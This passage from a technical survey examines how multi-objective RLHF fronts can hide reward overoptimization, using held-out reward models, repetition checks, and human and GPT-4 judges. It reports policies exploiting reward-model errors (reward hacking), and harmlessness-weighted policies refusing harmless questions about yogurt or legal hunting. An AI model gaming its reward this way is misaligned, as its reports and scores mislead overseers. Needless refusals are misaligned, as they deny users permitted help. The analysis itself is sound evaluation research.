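The experiments on ξ-PPO, ODIN and CGPO do not test a front over preference weights. Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the one ξ-PPO policy with the best held-out score. Xu and colleagues compared single CGPO policies with others on benchmarks. *ODIN* plots fronts, but they show quality against length for a single reward.

The two-reward example with independent errors and peaks gives an idea of what limits would do to a front. Each reward has a proxy point at an apparent score of 2, and each policy has at most 2 nats of KL divergence. Now suppose that training also stops as soon as either apparent score reaches 2:

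| Weights | Gold scores without limits | Gold scores with limits | Apparent scores with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.43, −0.89) | (1.60, −0.80) | (2.00, −0.80) |
| (½, ½) | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.17) | (−0.50, 1.00) | (−0.50, 2.00) |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

With the limits, the policy trained only for harmlessness is the most harmless of the three by gold reward, and the gold front regains its upper end. In the apparent scores this policy looks dominated, because the equally weighted policy is just as harmless and more helpful. The limits also lower the apparent hypervolume from 6.4 to 6.2. A researcher who judged the limits by the training rewards would conclude that they made the results slightly worse.

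Stopping the whole run when one reward reaches its limit is crude. If training instead held that reward at its limit and kept raising the other until it reached its own, every policy with two positive weights would end at apparent scores of (2, 2) once it could move 3.8 nats. The gold scores there are (1.44, 0.44). The front would then shrink to that point and its two ends, because the sizes of the positive weights would no longer matter.

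To offer a range of trade-offs, a developer would have to vary the thresholds instead, which can reach policies that no choice of weights selects. In the earlier example of A, B, C and E, the most harmless policy with a helpfulness of at least 2 is E. But the best stopping point for one reward can depend on the level of the other, as the fitted surface for intent and METEOR suggests. In that case, the developer would need separate gold measurements of each objective at several points along the front.

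## What held-out reward models and text checks find

Few developers can pay people to rate every policy along a front. A cheaper substitute for the gold reward is a reward model that was not used in training. The researcher scores each policy's existing responses with the new model and plots the averages as a held-out front. The apparent and held-out fronts use the same responses, so any difference between them comes from the scorers.

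### Rescoring the MAESTRO comparison

Lee and colleagues ran this test on MAESTRO and the methods they compared it with. All the policies started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and were trained on rewards from two GPT-2 models, one fitted to the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and the other to the helpfulness comparisons. Each method answered test prompts from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails at 11 preference weightings. They then scored the same responses with one new reward model per objective. The new harmlessness model came from Aira, a separate public project.

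MAESTRO's front was still the outermost on both datasets, but Rewards-in-Context's (RiC's) front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee's team conclude that RiC had fitted the particular reward models and not the objectives those models were meant to measure. Because RiC learns to match target scores, partly from its own high-scoring responses, it reproduces whatever the reward models score highly, including responses they overrate.

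Lee's team describe RiC as a method that "trains well" under the original reward models, but their own figures for BeaverTails give a different picture. These are the hypervolumes for harmlessness and helpfulness, scored with the training rewards (higher is better):

| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 |
| Panacea | 7.72 |
| RiC | 6.60 |

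Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that averages networks trained on skewed mixtures of the rewards. RiC was already last of the five, and the new scorers widened the gap, at least on this dataset.

The test also supports MAESTRO less firmly than its first place suggests. Lee's team plotted the held-out fronts without reporting hypervolumes, so the plot shows the order of the methods but not how much of MAESTRO's 12% lead over Bone Soups survived. They were also testing their own method, and they claim only that the top methods kept their order.

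They rescored harmlessness and helpfulness but not humor and helpfulness, where MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups was largest (8.87 against 6.98, or 27%). The humor score comes from a classifier that, according to the team, gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations. MAESTRO's system prompt describes humor in nearly the same terms, instructing the model to "keep it brief and casual" and to ask quick clarifying questions or add playful asides. A policy that follows these instructions will probably score well on humor whether or not its replies are funny.

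Some of MAESTRO's robustness may also come from milder optimization, since a policy that stays closer to the reference model usually exploits fewer reward errors. Lee's team point out that the same KL penalty restrains a single shared policy more than it restrains separate ones. If the shared policy ignored the preference weights entirely, each of two equally weighted rewards would have half the influence that it has on a policy trained for that reward alone. MAESTRO does respond to the weights, so the real difference is smaller.

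### Refusing to answer questions about yogurt

On HH-RLHF, the new scorers showed a fault in the original harmlessness model. When the weights favored harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original model scored these refusals positively, while the new one scored them negatively.

As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's held-out front got worse on both axes. The gold front in the two-reward example with peaks also bent inward in this way. On the apparent front, these refusals look like an ordinary trade of helpfulness for harmlessness.

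The new reward model may not be the better measure of harmlessness, however. Refusing to discuss yogurt harms nobody, so a strict measure of harmlessness should rate the refusal as safe. A reward model that scores it lower may be measuring general quality, including some helpfulness. Part of the difference between the two models' scores may therefore come from different definitions of harmlessness, in which case the gap between the fronts overestimates the training reward model's error. The refusals are still bad answers, and the apparent front did not show them.

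Lee's team treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are truly harmful and a refusal is the right response. One of their own examples, a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun, doesn't fit that description. With all the weight on helpfulness, MAESTRO lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice about local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so this refusal is more like the one about yogurt than a refusal to explain bomb-making. A held-out scorer that favored refusals, as the original model does, would not reveal the problem.

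### When a different scorer removes the front

The choice of reward model can determine whether a trade-off appears. Lee's team trained policies to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the original post. With a GPT-2 reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced a short front. When they replaced that model with one from OpenAssistant and retrained, the MAESTRO policy gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, so its front shrank to a single point. Even separate training runs for each weighting produced only a slight spread.

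The team explain this by measuring how much two reward models conflict. They had the starting model write responses and counted how often the reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

| Reward models compared | Data | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.66 |
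| Humor and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Humor and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Summary quality (GPT-2) and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Summary quality (OpenAssistant) and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.8% | −0.19 |

Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict strongly, while the rewards in the two summary pairs barely conflict. Lee's team argue that two nearly independent rewards leave little trade-off for any method to trace. This may be true in general, but it cannot explain why one summary pair gave a front and the other a point, because the two pairs have almost the same agreement figures. The two summary models may differ in something else, such as the scale of their scores, which changes the effect of the weights.

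These figures compare the scorers of two different objectives. Lee's team do not report the same statistic for a training model and the held-out model for the same objective, which would help to show how independent the rescoring was.

### Counting collapsed answers

Some failures are easy to find without a reward model. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with five others and noticed that many of the other methods' answers repeated themselves or stopped after a few words. They wrote a program that marks a response as collapsed if any phrase of up to four consecutive words occurs more than three times or if the response has fewer than five words.

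ParetoHqD fine-tunes a separate copy of Llama 2 for each choice of weights, each copy on only 100 responses. To choose them, it scores responses with the same two reward models that Lee's team used for training, finds those that few or no others dominate, and picks the ones closest to the requested trade-off. It then fine-tunes again on 50 of the best responses the fine-tuned models wrote.

The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF. Gu's team calculated the hypervolume (higher is better) from the reward models that guided training, and the collapse rate is an average over all the weightings.

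| Method | Collapse rate | Hypervolume | Weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 7.03% | 0.7526 | 11 |
| MODPO | 13.99% | 0.5074 | 5 |
| Rewarded Soups | 31.29% | 0.3605 | 11 |
| MORLHF | 35.39% | 0.3777 | 5 |
| RiC | 41.88% | 0.6325 | 11 |
| MOD | 49.71% | 0.3545 | 11 |

Hypervolume and collapse rate rank the five methods other than RiC in the same order, except that Rewarded Soups and MORLHF swap places. RiC has the second-highest hypervolume but also the second-worst collapse rate, at about two in five answers. Someone choosing between RiC and MODPO by hypervolume alone would pick RiC, whose answers collapse three times as often.

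This could happen if the reward models overrate repetitive text, or if RiC's other answers score well enough to make up for the collapsed ones. Separate average scores for collapsed and normal answers would distinguish between these explanations, but the published results give only one figure per method. Gu's team observed that the repetition in RiC's samples became worse as the weight on harmlessness increased. An answer with no content can do little harm, so a harmlessness reward model is unlikely to give it a low score.

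RiC beat Rewarded Soups by a wide margin here, 0.63 to 0.36, but lost to it in the MAESTRO comparison, 6.60 to 8.79. Both teams used the same base model and the same two reward models for scoring, though their prompts and training settings differed. The ranking of these methods therefore changed between the two comparisons even without a held-out scorer.

### Collapse without reward optimization

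The collapse rates are not clear evidence of overoptimization. By this test, 18.63% of the original Llama 2 model's answers collapse without any fine-tuning, and 35.74% collapse after supervised fine-tuning on HH-RLHF. MORLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning and ends at 35.39%, so reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards seems to have added nothing to its collapse rate.

Gu and colleagues do not blame reward exploitation either. They argue that adding the rewards together gives very different responses the same total, so the model learns conflicting patterns and its language breaks down. Their own comparisons only partly support this explanation. Fine-tuning on a small, high-scoring set made a large difference, but the rule used to select that set made almost none. A model fine-tuned on the 100 responses with the highest weighted sums collapsed in 6.74% of answers, compared with 6.11%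 for a model fine-tuned on 100 responses chosen by their own rule.

The high rate for supervised fine-tuning probably has more to do with the data than with scalarization. Gu's team present that model as an example of scalarized training, with responses ranked by their weighted sum. But by their description, they select as many responses as the whole dataset contains, so the ranking excludes none.

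The rate is 6 percentage points higher for RiC and 14 points higher for MOD than for supervised fine-tuning, so the methods themselves could have had a larger effect. RiC fine-tunes partly on its own responses, and MOD mixes the predictions of separate models, which can produce text that none of them would write alone. Either could raise the rate even if no reward model overrates bad text, although overrating could contribute to RiC's result.

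The test is crude. Taken literally, it would mark as collapsed any answer that uses the word "the" four times, which many 100-word answers do. The 7% rate for ParetoHqD suggests the actual program is more selective than its description. A recipe that uses the phrase "a cup of" four times would still fail. A one-character reply to a message that contains only emojis would also fail, and Gu's samples include such a case. Longer answers have more chances to repeat a phrase, so the test may also favor short ones.

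The test also misses bad answers that are fluent. One of the sample answers printed to demonstrate ParetoHqD's quality says the Black Lives Matter movement began with the killing of George Floyd in 2020, when it actually began in 2013. In another set of examples, ParetoHqD responds to both an extortion plan and a request for help with stolen credit cards with a refusal, a suggestion to do something else and some web addresses. The test checks for repetition only within each answer, so it cannot detect a policy that gives nearly the same answer to every prompt.

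Despite these faults, the phrase count is a useful addition to a reward model. It was not fitted to human preferences, so it cannot have inherited the labelers' preference for long answers or polite refusals. Anyone can also check a flagged answer by reading it.

### Role-play tests that differ from the rewards

Measuring qualities that were not training objectives is a broader test than using a new scorer or counting phrases. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *MOA* for language models that play characters. During training, GPT-4o graded each response for basic dialogue skills, knowledge of the character, and style. The team then tested the policies on two benchmarks, PersonaGym and RoleMRC, with five measures each.

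They trained one version of the policy on each reward alone. Training for basic dialogue improved how well the policy followed instructions. Training for knowledge made it more consistent with the character's background, but substantially lowered its speaking style scores on both benchmarks. They had noticed that long answers with bullet points score highly for knowledge and often break character. In this case the style measures can detect the damage because they penalize a feature that the knowledge reward encourages.

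The clearest warning comes from a version trained on all three rewards, with no instruction to reason before answering and with one GPT-4o response added to each group of training samples. Its training rewards rose, but more slowly later in training. The table compares it with the full method and with its starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Measure | Starting model | Version without reasoning | Full MOA |
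|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaGym, average | 4.58 | 4.71 | 4.75 |
| RoleMRC, average | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| RoleMRC, instructions over several turns | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| RoleMRC, priority of instructions | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The version without reasoning looks like an improvement on PersonaGym, but on RoleMRC it lost more than half of its ability to follow instructions over several turns and to respect their priority. GPT-4o was the judge in every case, so the contrast comes from what the benchmarks measure. Neither a plot of the three training rewards nor a held-out reward model for any of the same three qualities would have shown the loss.

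Liao's team also had Claude regrade PersonaGym answers from two models, which GPT-4o had graded originally. GPT-4o's average fell from 4.85 to 4.66, and MOA's fell from 4.75 to 4.66. If MOA had learned mainly to exploit GPT-4o's errors as a judge, its score should have fallen more than that of a model with no such training, but it fell less. This is mildly reassuring, though GPT-4o's score may have fallen more because it had overrated its own answers. The team did not rescore the starting model, so the test does not show how much of MOA's improvement over it would remain under a different judge.

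### Image generators and scorers outside the mixture

The most complete results on rewards held out of a multi-reward mixture come from image generation. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on four rewards and also reported scores on three they did not train on: Aesthetic, PickScore and ImageReward. Four of their policies maximized differently weighted sums of the training rewards, and on average all four scored above the starting model on every training reward.

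Results are mixed on the scores outside the training mixture. The table lists the weights for the training rewards in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

| Policy | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.277 | 22.744 | 1.150 |
| Weights 1:1:1:1 | 6.284 | 22.690 | 1.146 |
| Weights 2:3:2:3 | 6.285 | 22.684 | 1.164 |
| Weights 2:2:3:3 | 6.279 | 22.693 | 1.157 |
| Weights 4:4:1:1 | 6.304 | 22.705 | 1.157 |
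| PG-OT (the team's method) | 6.359 | 22.816 | 1.181 |

PickScore fell for every weighted sum. With equal weights, two of the three outside scores fell while all four training rewards rose. The changes are small, and the table has no measure of variation between runs, so individual differences may be noise. The team reported the best checkpoint for each baseline, so the results probably leave out some of the damage from longer training.

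PG-OT scored lower than the equally weighted policy on two training rewards, CLIP and HPS, but higher on all three scorers outside the mixture. Comparing the policies only on those two training rewards would therefore have reversed their ranking. For each prompt, PG-OT first collects the best trade-offs among 50 images from the starting model, then trains toward them. It also stops using reward models that begin to cause visible problems.

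These problems can be detected because training fails in regular ways. Ba's team collected images from the early stages of collapse for each reward model and had a vision-language model summarize the typical signs. During training, a vision-language model checks for those signs at fixed intervals. If it finds them, the system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases, and its checks added only 0.4% overhead to training. In these experiments the system eventually kept only the ICT and HP reward models. Like the phrase count, this check looks for kinds of failure that have already been described.

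Training with equal weights raised every average reward, but only 12.7% of images beat the starting model on all four training rewards at once. A policy trained on HP alone reached 13.7%, higher than any of the four weighted sums, and PG-OT reached 17.1%.

Ten people also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the starting model in 76% of comparisons, and to the policy trained on a weighted sum of the rewards (2:3:2:3) in 80%. The similar figures suggest that raising all four rewards with a weighted sum did little to improve the image quality people could see.

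### Errors that both scorers share

A held-out reward model exposes only the errors that it doesn't share with the training model. The normal model from the two-reward example shows how much this matters. Take the policy trained for harmlessness alone, which has an apparent gain of 2.83 and a gold gain of 1.41 at a KL divergence of 2 nats. Let the held-out score be the gold reward plus an error with the same variance as the training model's error, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. The average held-out score then rises by

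λ · (Var(g) + ρ · Var(e)) = 1.41 · (1 + ρ)

| Correlation between errors, ρ | Held-out gain | Share of the overstatement exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.77 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2.47 | 25% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0% |

If the two reward models share half of their error variance, the held-out gain is still 50% above the gold gain. A researcher who saw the gain drop from 2.83 to 2.12 might reasonably think the held-out model had corrected the problem.

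Reward models fitted to the same labelers' comparisons are likely to share errors, which is why Bai and colleagues called their split-data test inconclusive. Using different datasets helps less if their labelers had similar habits. The OpenAssistant labelers also tended to prefer longer responses, so a held-out model fitted to their comparisons would probably reward length as well. Reward models may also share errors because they were built from similar pretrained language models.

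A held-out reward model can repeat the training reward model's wrong ranking if the two share errors. Suppose that method A has a real gain of 1.0 and an error of 0.2, while method B has a real gain of 0.7 and an error of 0.8. The training reward model puts B ahead, by 1.5 to 1.2. If the held-out model shares a quarter of each error, it scores A at 1.05 and B at 0.90, which is the right order. If it shares three quarters, it scores A at 1.15 and B at 1.30, so B still leads. MAESTRO's first place under both the training and held-out models is therefore good evidence only to the extent that their errors differ. Lee's team do not describe the held-out models' training data when they present the test.

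Even when its errors are independent of the training model's, a held-out scorer can be wrong where the training model is right. When Ba's team trained their image generator for 400 steps on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. ICT and HP are the two most accurate reward models in the study, and they predict human preferences almost equally well. A researcher who held out only one of them would conclude that the training had worked or had done harm, depending on which one it was.

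The accuracy figures do not establish which conclusion is right. One of the two datasets used to measure accuracy came from the earlier paper that introduced ICT, which may favor ICT. Both datasets also consist of ordinary high-quality images, while the disagreement concerns images from a generator trained for 400 steps to maximize another score.

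## What people and language-model judges find

Human ratings are the most direct check on a published front, because reward models are fitted to imitate them. Many researchers use a strong language model as a judge instead, to save time and money. Either kind of rater can test whether a policy beats a baseline overall. A different test is needed to check whether the ends of the front are as far apart as plotted and whether each change in the weights moves the policy in the right direction, because a policy that gives the same good answer at every weighting can win most comparisons with a baseline even though its front is a single point.

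### Safe RLHF: four models on two axes

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a policy for helpfulness while a Lagrange multiplier, like those in ξ-PPO, keeps the average harm score near a threshold. The team started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, and ran three rounds of training, which produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected new human comparisons and fitted new reward and cost models.

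Crowdworkers and GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to the same prompts, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. From the win rates, the team fitted Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An Elo score is a Bradley–Terry strength on another scale. If one model beats another in a share p of comparisons, the gap between them is

Elo gap = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The table gives Beaver-v3's gain over Alpaca-7B, with the win rate that each gap implies in brackets.

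| Rater | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |

The team call the human and GPT-4 ratings almost consistent, and both show that training improved helpfulness and harmlessness by a wide margin. But on a plot of the human scores, the policy moved mostly toward helpfulness, while on a plot of GPT-4's scores it moved slightly more toward harmlessness.

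*Safe RLHF* fitted one reward model and one cost model to comparisons from all three rounds and used them only for evaluation. Scores from these models improved from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, in line with the raters' overall judgment. Crowdworkers also labeled each answer as safe or harmful, and the harmful share fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This share doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, so it is a useful complement to Elo.

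The four models are successive versions of one policy, so the human ratings show steady progress but do not trace a front.

### From wins to coordinates

A researcher can place a policy on two axes by having raters compare it with a fixed baseline, once for each objective, and plotting the two win rates. If a policy beats the starting model in 70% of comparisons on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness, its point is (70%, 40%), or (+147, −70) in Elo.

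The policies' positions on the plot depend on which pairs the raters compared. Suppose policy P beats the starting model in 70% of helpfulness comparisons and policy Q beats it in 80%. With the starting model at 0, their Elo scores are 147 and 241. If raters then compare P and Q directly and split evenly, no pair of scores can match all three results. A Bradley–Terry fit with the same number of comparisons for each pair puts P at 178 and Q at 204, which shrinks the gap from 94 points to about 25.

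Win rates also depend on how a paper treats ties, so they are not comparable between papers with different rules. If a policy wins 50% of comparisons, loses 10% and ties the rest, its win rate is 83% without the ties and about 70% if raters must guess a winner for each tie.

### Personalized Soups: people and GPT-4 pick different winners

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, compared six methods using both human and language-model judges. They defined three pairs of opposite preferences for answers: written for a schoolchild or an expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user has one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations. The policies were versions of Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned model.

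P-Soups, the team's own method, trains one policy per preference and averages the policies' parameters, as in Rewarded Soups. Prompted-MORL (P-MORL) uses reinforcement learning to train one policy on all eight combinations of preferences, with the preferences written into the prompt. Multi-task training fine-tunes a model on the answers GPT-4 preferred.

For each pair of methods, GPT-4 made 400 comparisons and 24 crowdworkers together made 240. In each comparison, a method scored +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss on each of the user's three preferences, and the sign of the total decided the winner. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

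| Method | GPT-4 | People, as published | People, recalculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Multi-task training | 53.0% | 52.2% | 57.5% |
| P-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% | 57.2% |
| Prompting only | 51.7% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Starting model | 44.0% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF, one general reward | 43.6% | 46.7% | 42.6% |

The last column is needed because the published human percentages do not always match the win and loss totals in the paper's appendix. For example, multi-task training has a published win rate of 58.6% against the starting model, but its 118 wins and 58 losses give 67.0%. The recalculation changes which method people liked best, but P-Soups, which GPT-4 rated highest, ranks below P-MORL in both versions of the human results.

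GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agree on the winner in 12 of the 15 pairings. In two others, the published tables contradict each other. In the remaining pairing, P-MORL against P-Soups, the crowdworkers favored P-MORL by 86 to 67, while GPT-4 favored P-Soups by 174 to 154.

The results depended more on what the judge was asked than on which judge was used. Ordinary RLHF came last when GPT-4 scored the answers on the user's three preferences, and first when GPT-4 chose the more helpful answer. None of the personalized methods had trained on general helpfulness, so the second test measured a loss of general helpfulness that the main results leave out.

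Jang's team report win rates but not reward scores, so their results do not show whether a ranking by reward models would have held up. The reward models still influenced the results, because for each method trained by reinforcement learning, the team kept the version with the highest average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for the final evaluation. This selection favors versions that exploit the reward models on those prompts.

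### How many comparisons a gap needs

The crowdworkers' preference for P-MORL over P-Soups could be due to chance. P-MORL won 86 of the 153 comparisons that were not ties (56.2%), and the 95% confidence interval, about 48% to 64%, includes 50%. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-MORL's win rate was 47.0%, and the interval, about 42% to 52%, also includes 50%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the methods are equal, a researcher needs about

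n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

comparisons that are not ties. For p = 0.562, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.417 = 1.397 and the denominator is 0.0621. The ratio is 22.5, and its square is about 506. In this contest 87 of the 240 comparisons, or 36%, were ties, so the team would have needed about 794 comparisons in all, more than three times as many as they had.

| True win rate | Elo gap | Comparisons needed, without ties |
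|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 65% | 108 | about 85 |
| 70% | 147 | about 47 |

These numbers are minimums, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent. GPT-4's 400 comparisons per pair came from 50 prompts, each used for eight combinations. If results for the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 comparisons give about as much information as 235 independent ones.

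Inconsistent raters further increase the number of comparisons needed. In the *Safe RLHF* project, crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference, so asking about each quality separately gave more consistent ratings. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and 69% agreement implies a q of about 0.81. With such raters, a policy that is better on 70% of prompts would win only about 62% of comparisons, and detecting the difference would take 127 comparisons instead of the 47 needed with error-free raters.

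Showing that the two ends of a front differ takes far fewer comparisons than confirming the order of neighboring points. For example, if a front has policies at 11 evenly spaced weightings and the most helpful beats the least helpful in 75% of comparisons, about 29 comparisons are enough to show that the ends differ. If the steps between them are equal in Elo, each policy beats its less helpful neighbor only 52.7% of the time, and confirming a single step takes about 2,600 comparisons. A modest study therefore can't confirm the order of points at steps of 0.1, but it can still test for an overall trend by pooling all the weightings.

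Comparing two methods along the whole front also takes many comparisons. With 11 weightings and two objectives there are 22 contests, and detecting a true win rate of 60% in each would take more than 4,200 comparisons in total, not counting ties. Jang's team had 30 human comparisons for each combination of preferences. P-MORL beat P-Soups 11 to 3, with 16 ties, for expert, informative and unfriendly answers, and lost 15 to 7 for simple, concise and unfriendly ones. These samples are too small to establish where either method is better.

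### Fronts scored by language models

Human raters have evaluated little of the fronts. *Safe RLHF* had them rate successive versions of a model, and *Personalized Soups* had them rate combinations of preferences that were either on or off. Ba's team, working on image generators, had ten people compare their method with a single weighted sum of the rewards. The evidence on graded preference weights comes mainly from language-model judges.

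*Safe RLHF* includes one such front. The team trained seven policies on the helpfulness reward minus ν times the harm score, with ν ranging from 0.01 (about 99% of the weight on helpfulness) to 100 (about 99% on harm). GPT-4 alone judged the policies, comparing each with Alpaca-7B. Policies with ν of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved on one objective at the expense of the other. Those with ν of 1 and 2 improved less than the policy trained with the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 had found a much smaller gain in helpfulness for Beaver-v3 than people did, so the front could have a different shape if people judged the policies.

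To evaluate MODPO, Zhou and colleagues had GPT models, which were independent of the training, compare policies at six weightings with the starting model. The win-rate fronts resembled those from their synthetic experiment, and MODPO's was again better than MORLHF's.

The positions on that front are probably too favorable. Zhou's team tested each policy at every tenth of a pass through the data and plotted only the results that were on a front. Suppose a policy's true win rate stays at 70% and each test uses 100 prompts. One measurement then has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the best of ten independent measurements is on average about 7 points too high. This selection affects both methods, so it distorts their positions more than their ranking.

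In *Conditional Language Policy* (CLP), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) treat the quality of a front and its steerability as separate goals. Their method keeps a separate copy of some or all of the network's parameters for each reward and averages the copies according to the user's weights. Unlike Rewarded Soups, CLP trains the averaged networks on many different weightings, including intermediate ones.

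The main experiments used small T5 models that summarize news articles. Measured by the training rewards, the two larger versions of CLP dominated Rewarded Soups. A baseline that only wrote the weights into the prompt also largely dominated Rewarded Soups, but its points were bunched together. Overall win rates could make this baseline look as good as CLP, even though adjusting the weights would change its outputs very little.

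The team also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, rate summaries for quality and steerability. They report that its ratings favored CLP on both, in agreement with the reward-based results. The rewards came from ROUGE (a formula for overlap with a reference summary), a model of factual consistency, and a model of summary quality fitted to human comparisons, not from Gemini.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, take the prompt-based route. Their method, MO-ODPO, has four steps:

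1. It draws random preference weights and writes them into the prompt.
2. The policy produces two responses.
3. Reward models score both responses on each objective, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one.
4. The policy takes a DPO step on this pair.

Gupta's team report that MO-ODPO dominates the baselines on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, and that users can steer it well. They argue that training on newly sampled responses avoids the mismatch between the policy and older comparison data. But the reward models' scores determine the winner of every pair, so a front that dominates by those scores needs the same independent check as one from MORLHF.

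In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the proposed way of choosing training comparisons has the highest average reward in all nine settings but the highest win rate in only six. The two measures can rank methods differently even if every score is right. For example, a method that gains 3 points on 40% of prompts and loses half a point on the rest is 0.9 points better on average but wins only 40% of the time.

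### Why a judge is not automatically independent

A judge that labeled the training data can favor the policies trained on those labels. This could happen in MINT, which uses the same judge for training and evaluation. *Personalized Soups* allows a partial test of this bias, because GPT-4 both labeled the data for its reward models and judged the results. GPT-4 preferred P-MORL to the starting model in 53.4% of comparisons and P-Soups in 59.9%, while Jang and colleagues report 62.7% and 60.6% for people. These results don't show the bias, which should have made GPT-4 favor the trained policies more than people did.

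The result is reassuring about that one bias, but it does not settle whether P-MORL or P-Soups is better. Both methods learned from GPT-4's labels, so those labels do not explain why GPT-4 preferred P-Soups. Chance may be the whole explanation, because there were so few comparisons. The further claim that P-Soups beats P-MORL by 59% on 16 combinations, including sassy and sarcastic answers, is based only on GPT-4's judgments.

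A judge can also share the reward models' biases without having supplied any labels, sometimes because the bias is built into the judge's instructions. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to prompts with images, uses a helpfulness rubric that rules out high scores for brief answers, so any human or model judge that follows it will favor length. In the CLP experiments, ROUGE and the summary-quality model tend to score longer summaries higher, while the factual-consistency model scores concise ones higher. A judge that prefers detail would therefore overrate the end of the front with longer summaries.

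Suppose policy A's answers are more helpful than policy B's by a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.3, so A should win 57% of comparisons. If B's answers are longer and the judge gives them a bonus of 0.5 for length, the gap becomes −0.2 and A wins only 45%. Random mistakes by raters pull win rates toward 50% but leave the better policy ahead on average. A bias that raters share can put the worse policy ahead, as it can with held-out reward models, and more comparisons then make the wrong result look more certain.

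Two papers' results may also agree because their judges receive nearly the same instructions. Zhou's team adapted their prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the *Safe RLHF* code. These prompts tell the judge to score each answer from 1 to 10 and to avoid ties, even when the answers are equally good. The two papers' fronts could therefore share any distortion that the wording causes.

Researchers often use a small judge-based test to confirm their reward model results. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) scores its policies with the same reward and cost models that trained them. Because those models "may have bias", the paper adds comparisons by GPT-4o, including 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF to check that the two evaluations agree. A test with 100 prompts can reliably detect a win rate of about 64% or more, so it can confirm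 a large improvement over a baseline but would usually miss the smaller gaps between competing methods on a front.

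## How to measure a front so that overoptimization shows

Held-out scorers, text checks and human raters each catch errors that the training rewards miss. A laboratory can combine them by adding five steps to the usual plot. The resource estimates below assume two objectives, 11 weightings and 1,000 test prompts.

1. Score every response with the training reward models and again with held-out ones. This takes 22,000 extra scores, which is cheap compared with training.
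2. Plot both fronts on the same axes, with a line from each policy's apparent score to its held-out score. Rescaling each scorer so that the starting model's responses have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one makes the scales roughly comparable. Dominated policies should stay on the plot, because a user could have picked one of them. This step costs almost nothing.
3. Report the KL divergence of every policy, since a method can take the lead just by moving further from the reference model. The reference model has to process each response once.
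4. Train at several optimization strengths as well as several weightings. This is the expensive step, because four strengths turn 11 training runs into 44. Testing only the two ends and the middle of the front reduces this to 12, and a method that covers all weightings with one policy needs only four.
5. Have people rate a small sample of the optimized policies' responses on each objective. With 100 responses from each of three policies and two objectives, this takes 600 ratings.

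### Varying the optimization strength

For single rewards, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a separate policy at each strength of the KL penalty, roughly to convergence. Recording reward and KL divergence at intervals during one run would have taken less compute, but they avoided this because longer training could find a policy with the same KL divergence and a higher reward.

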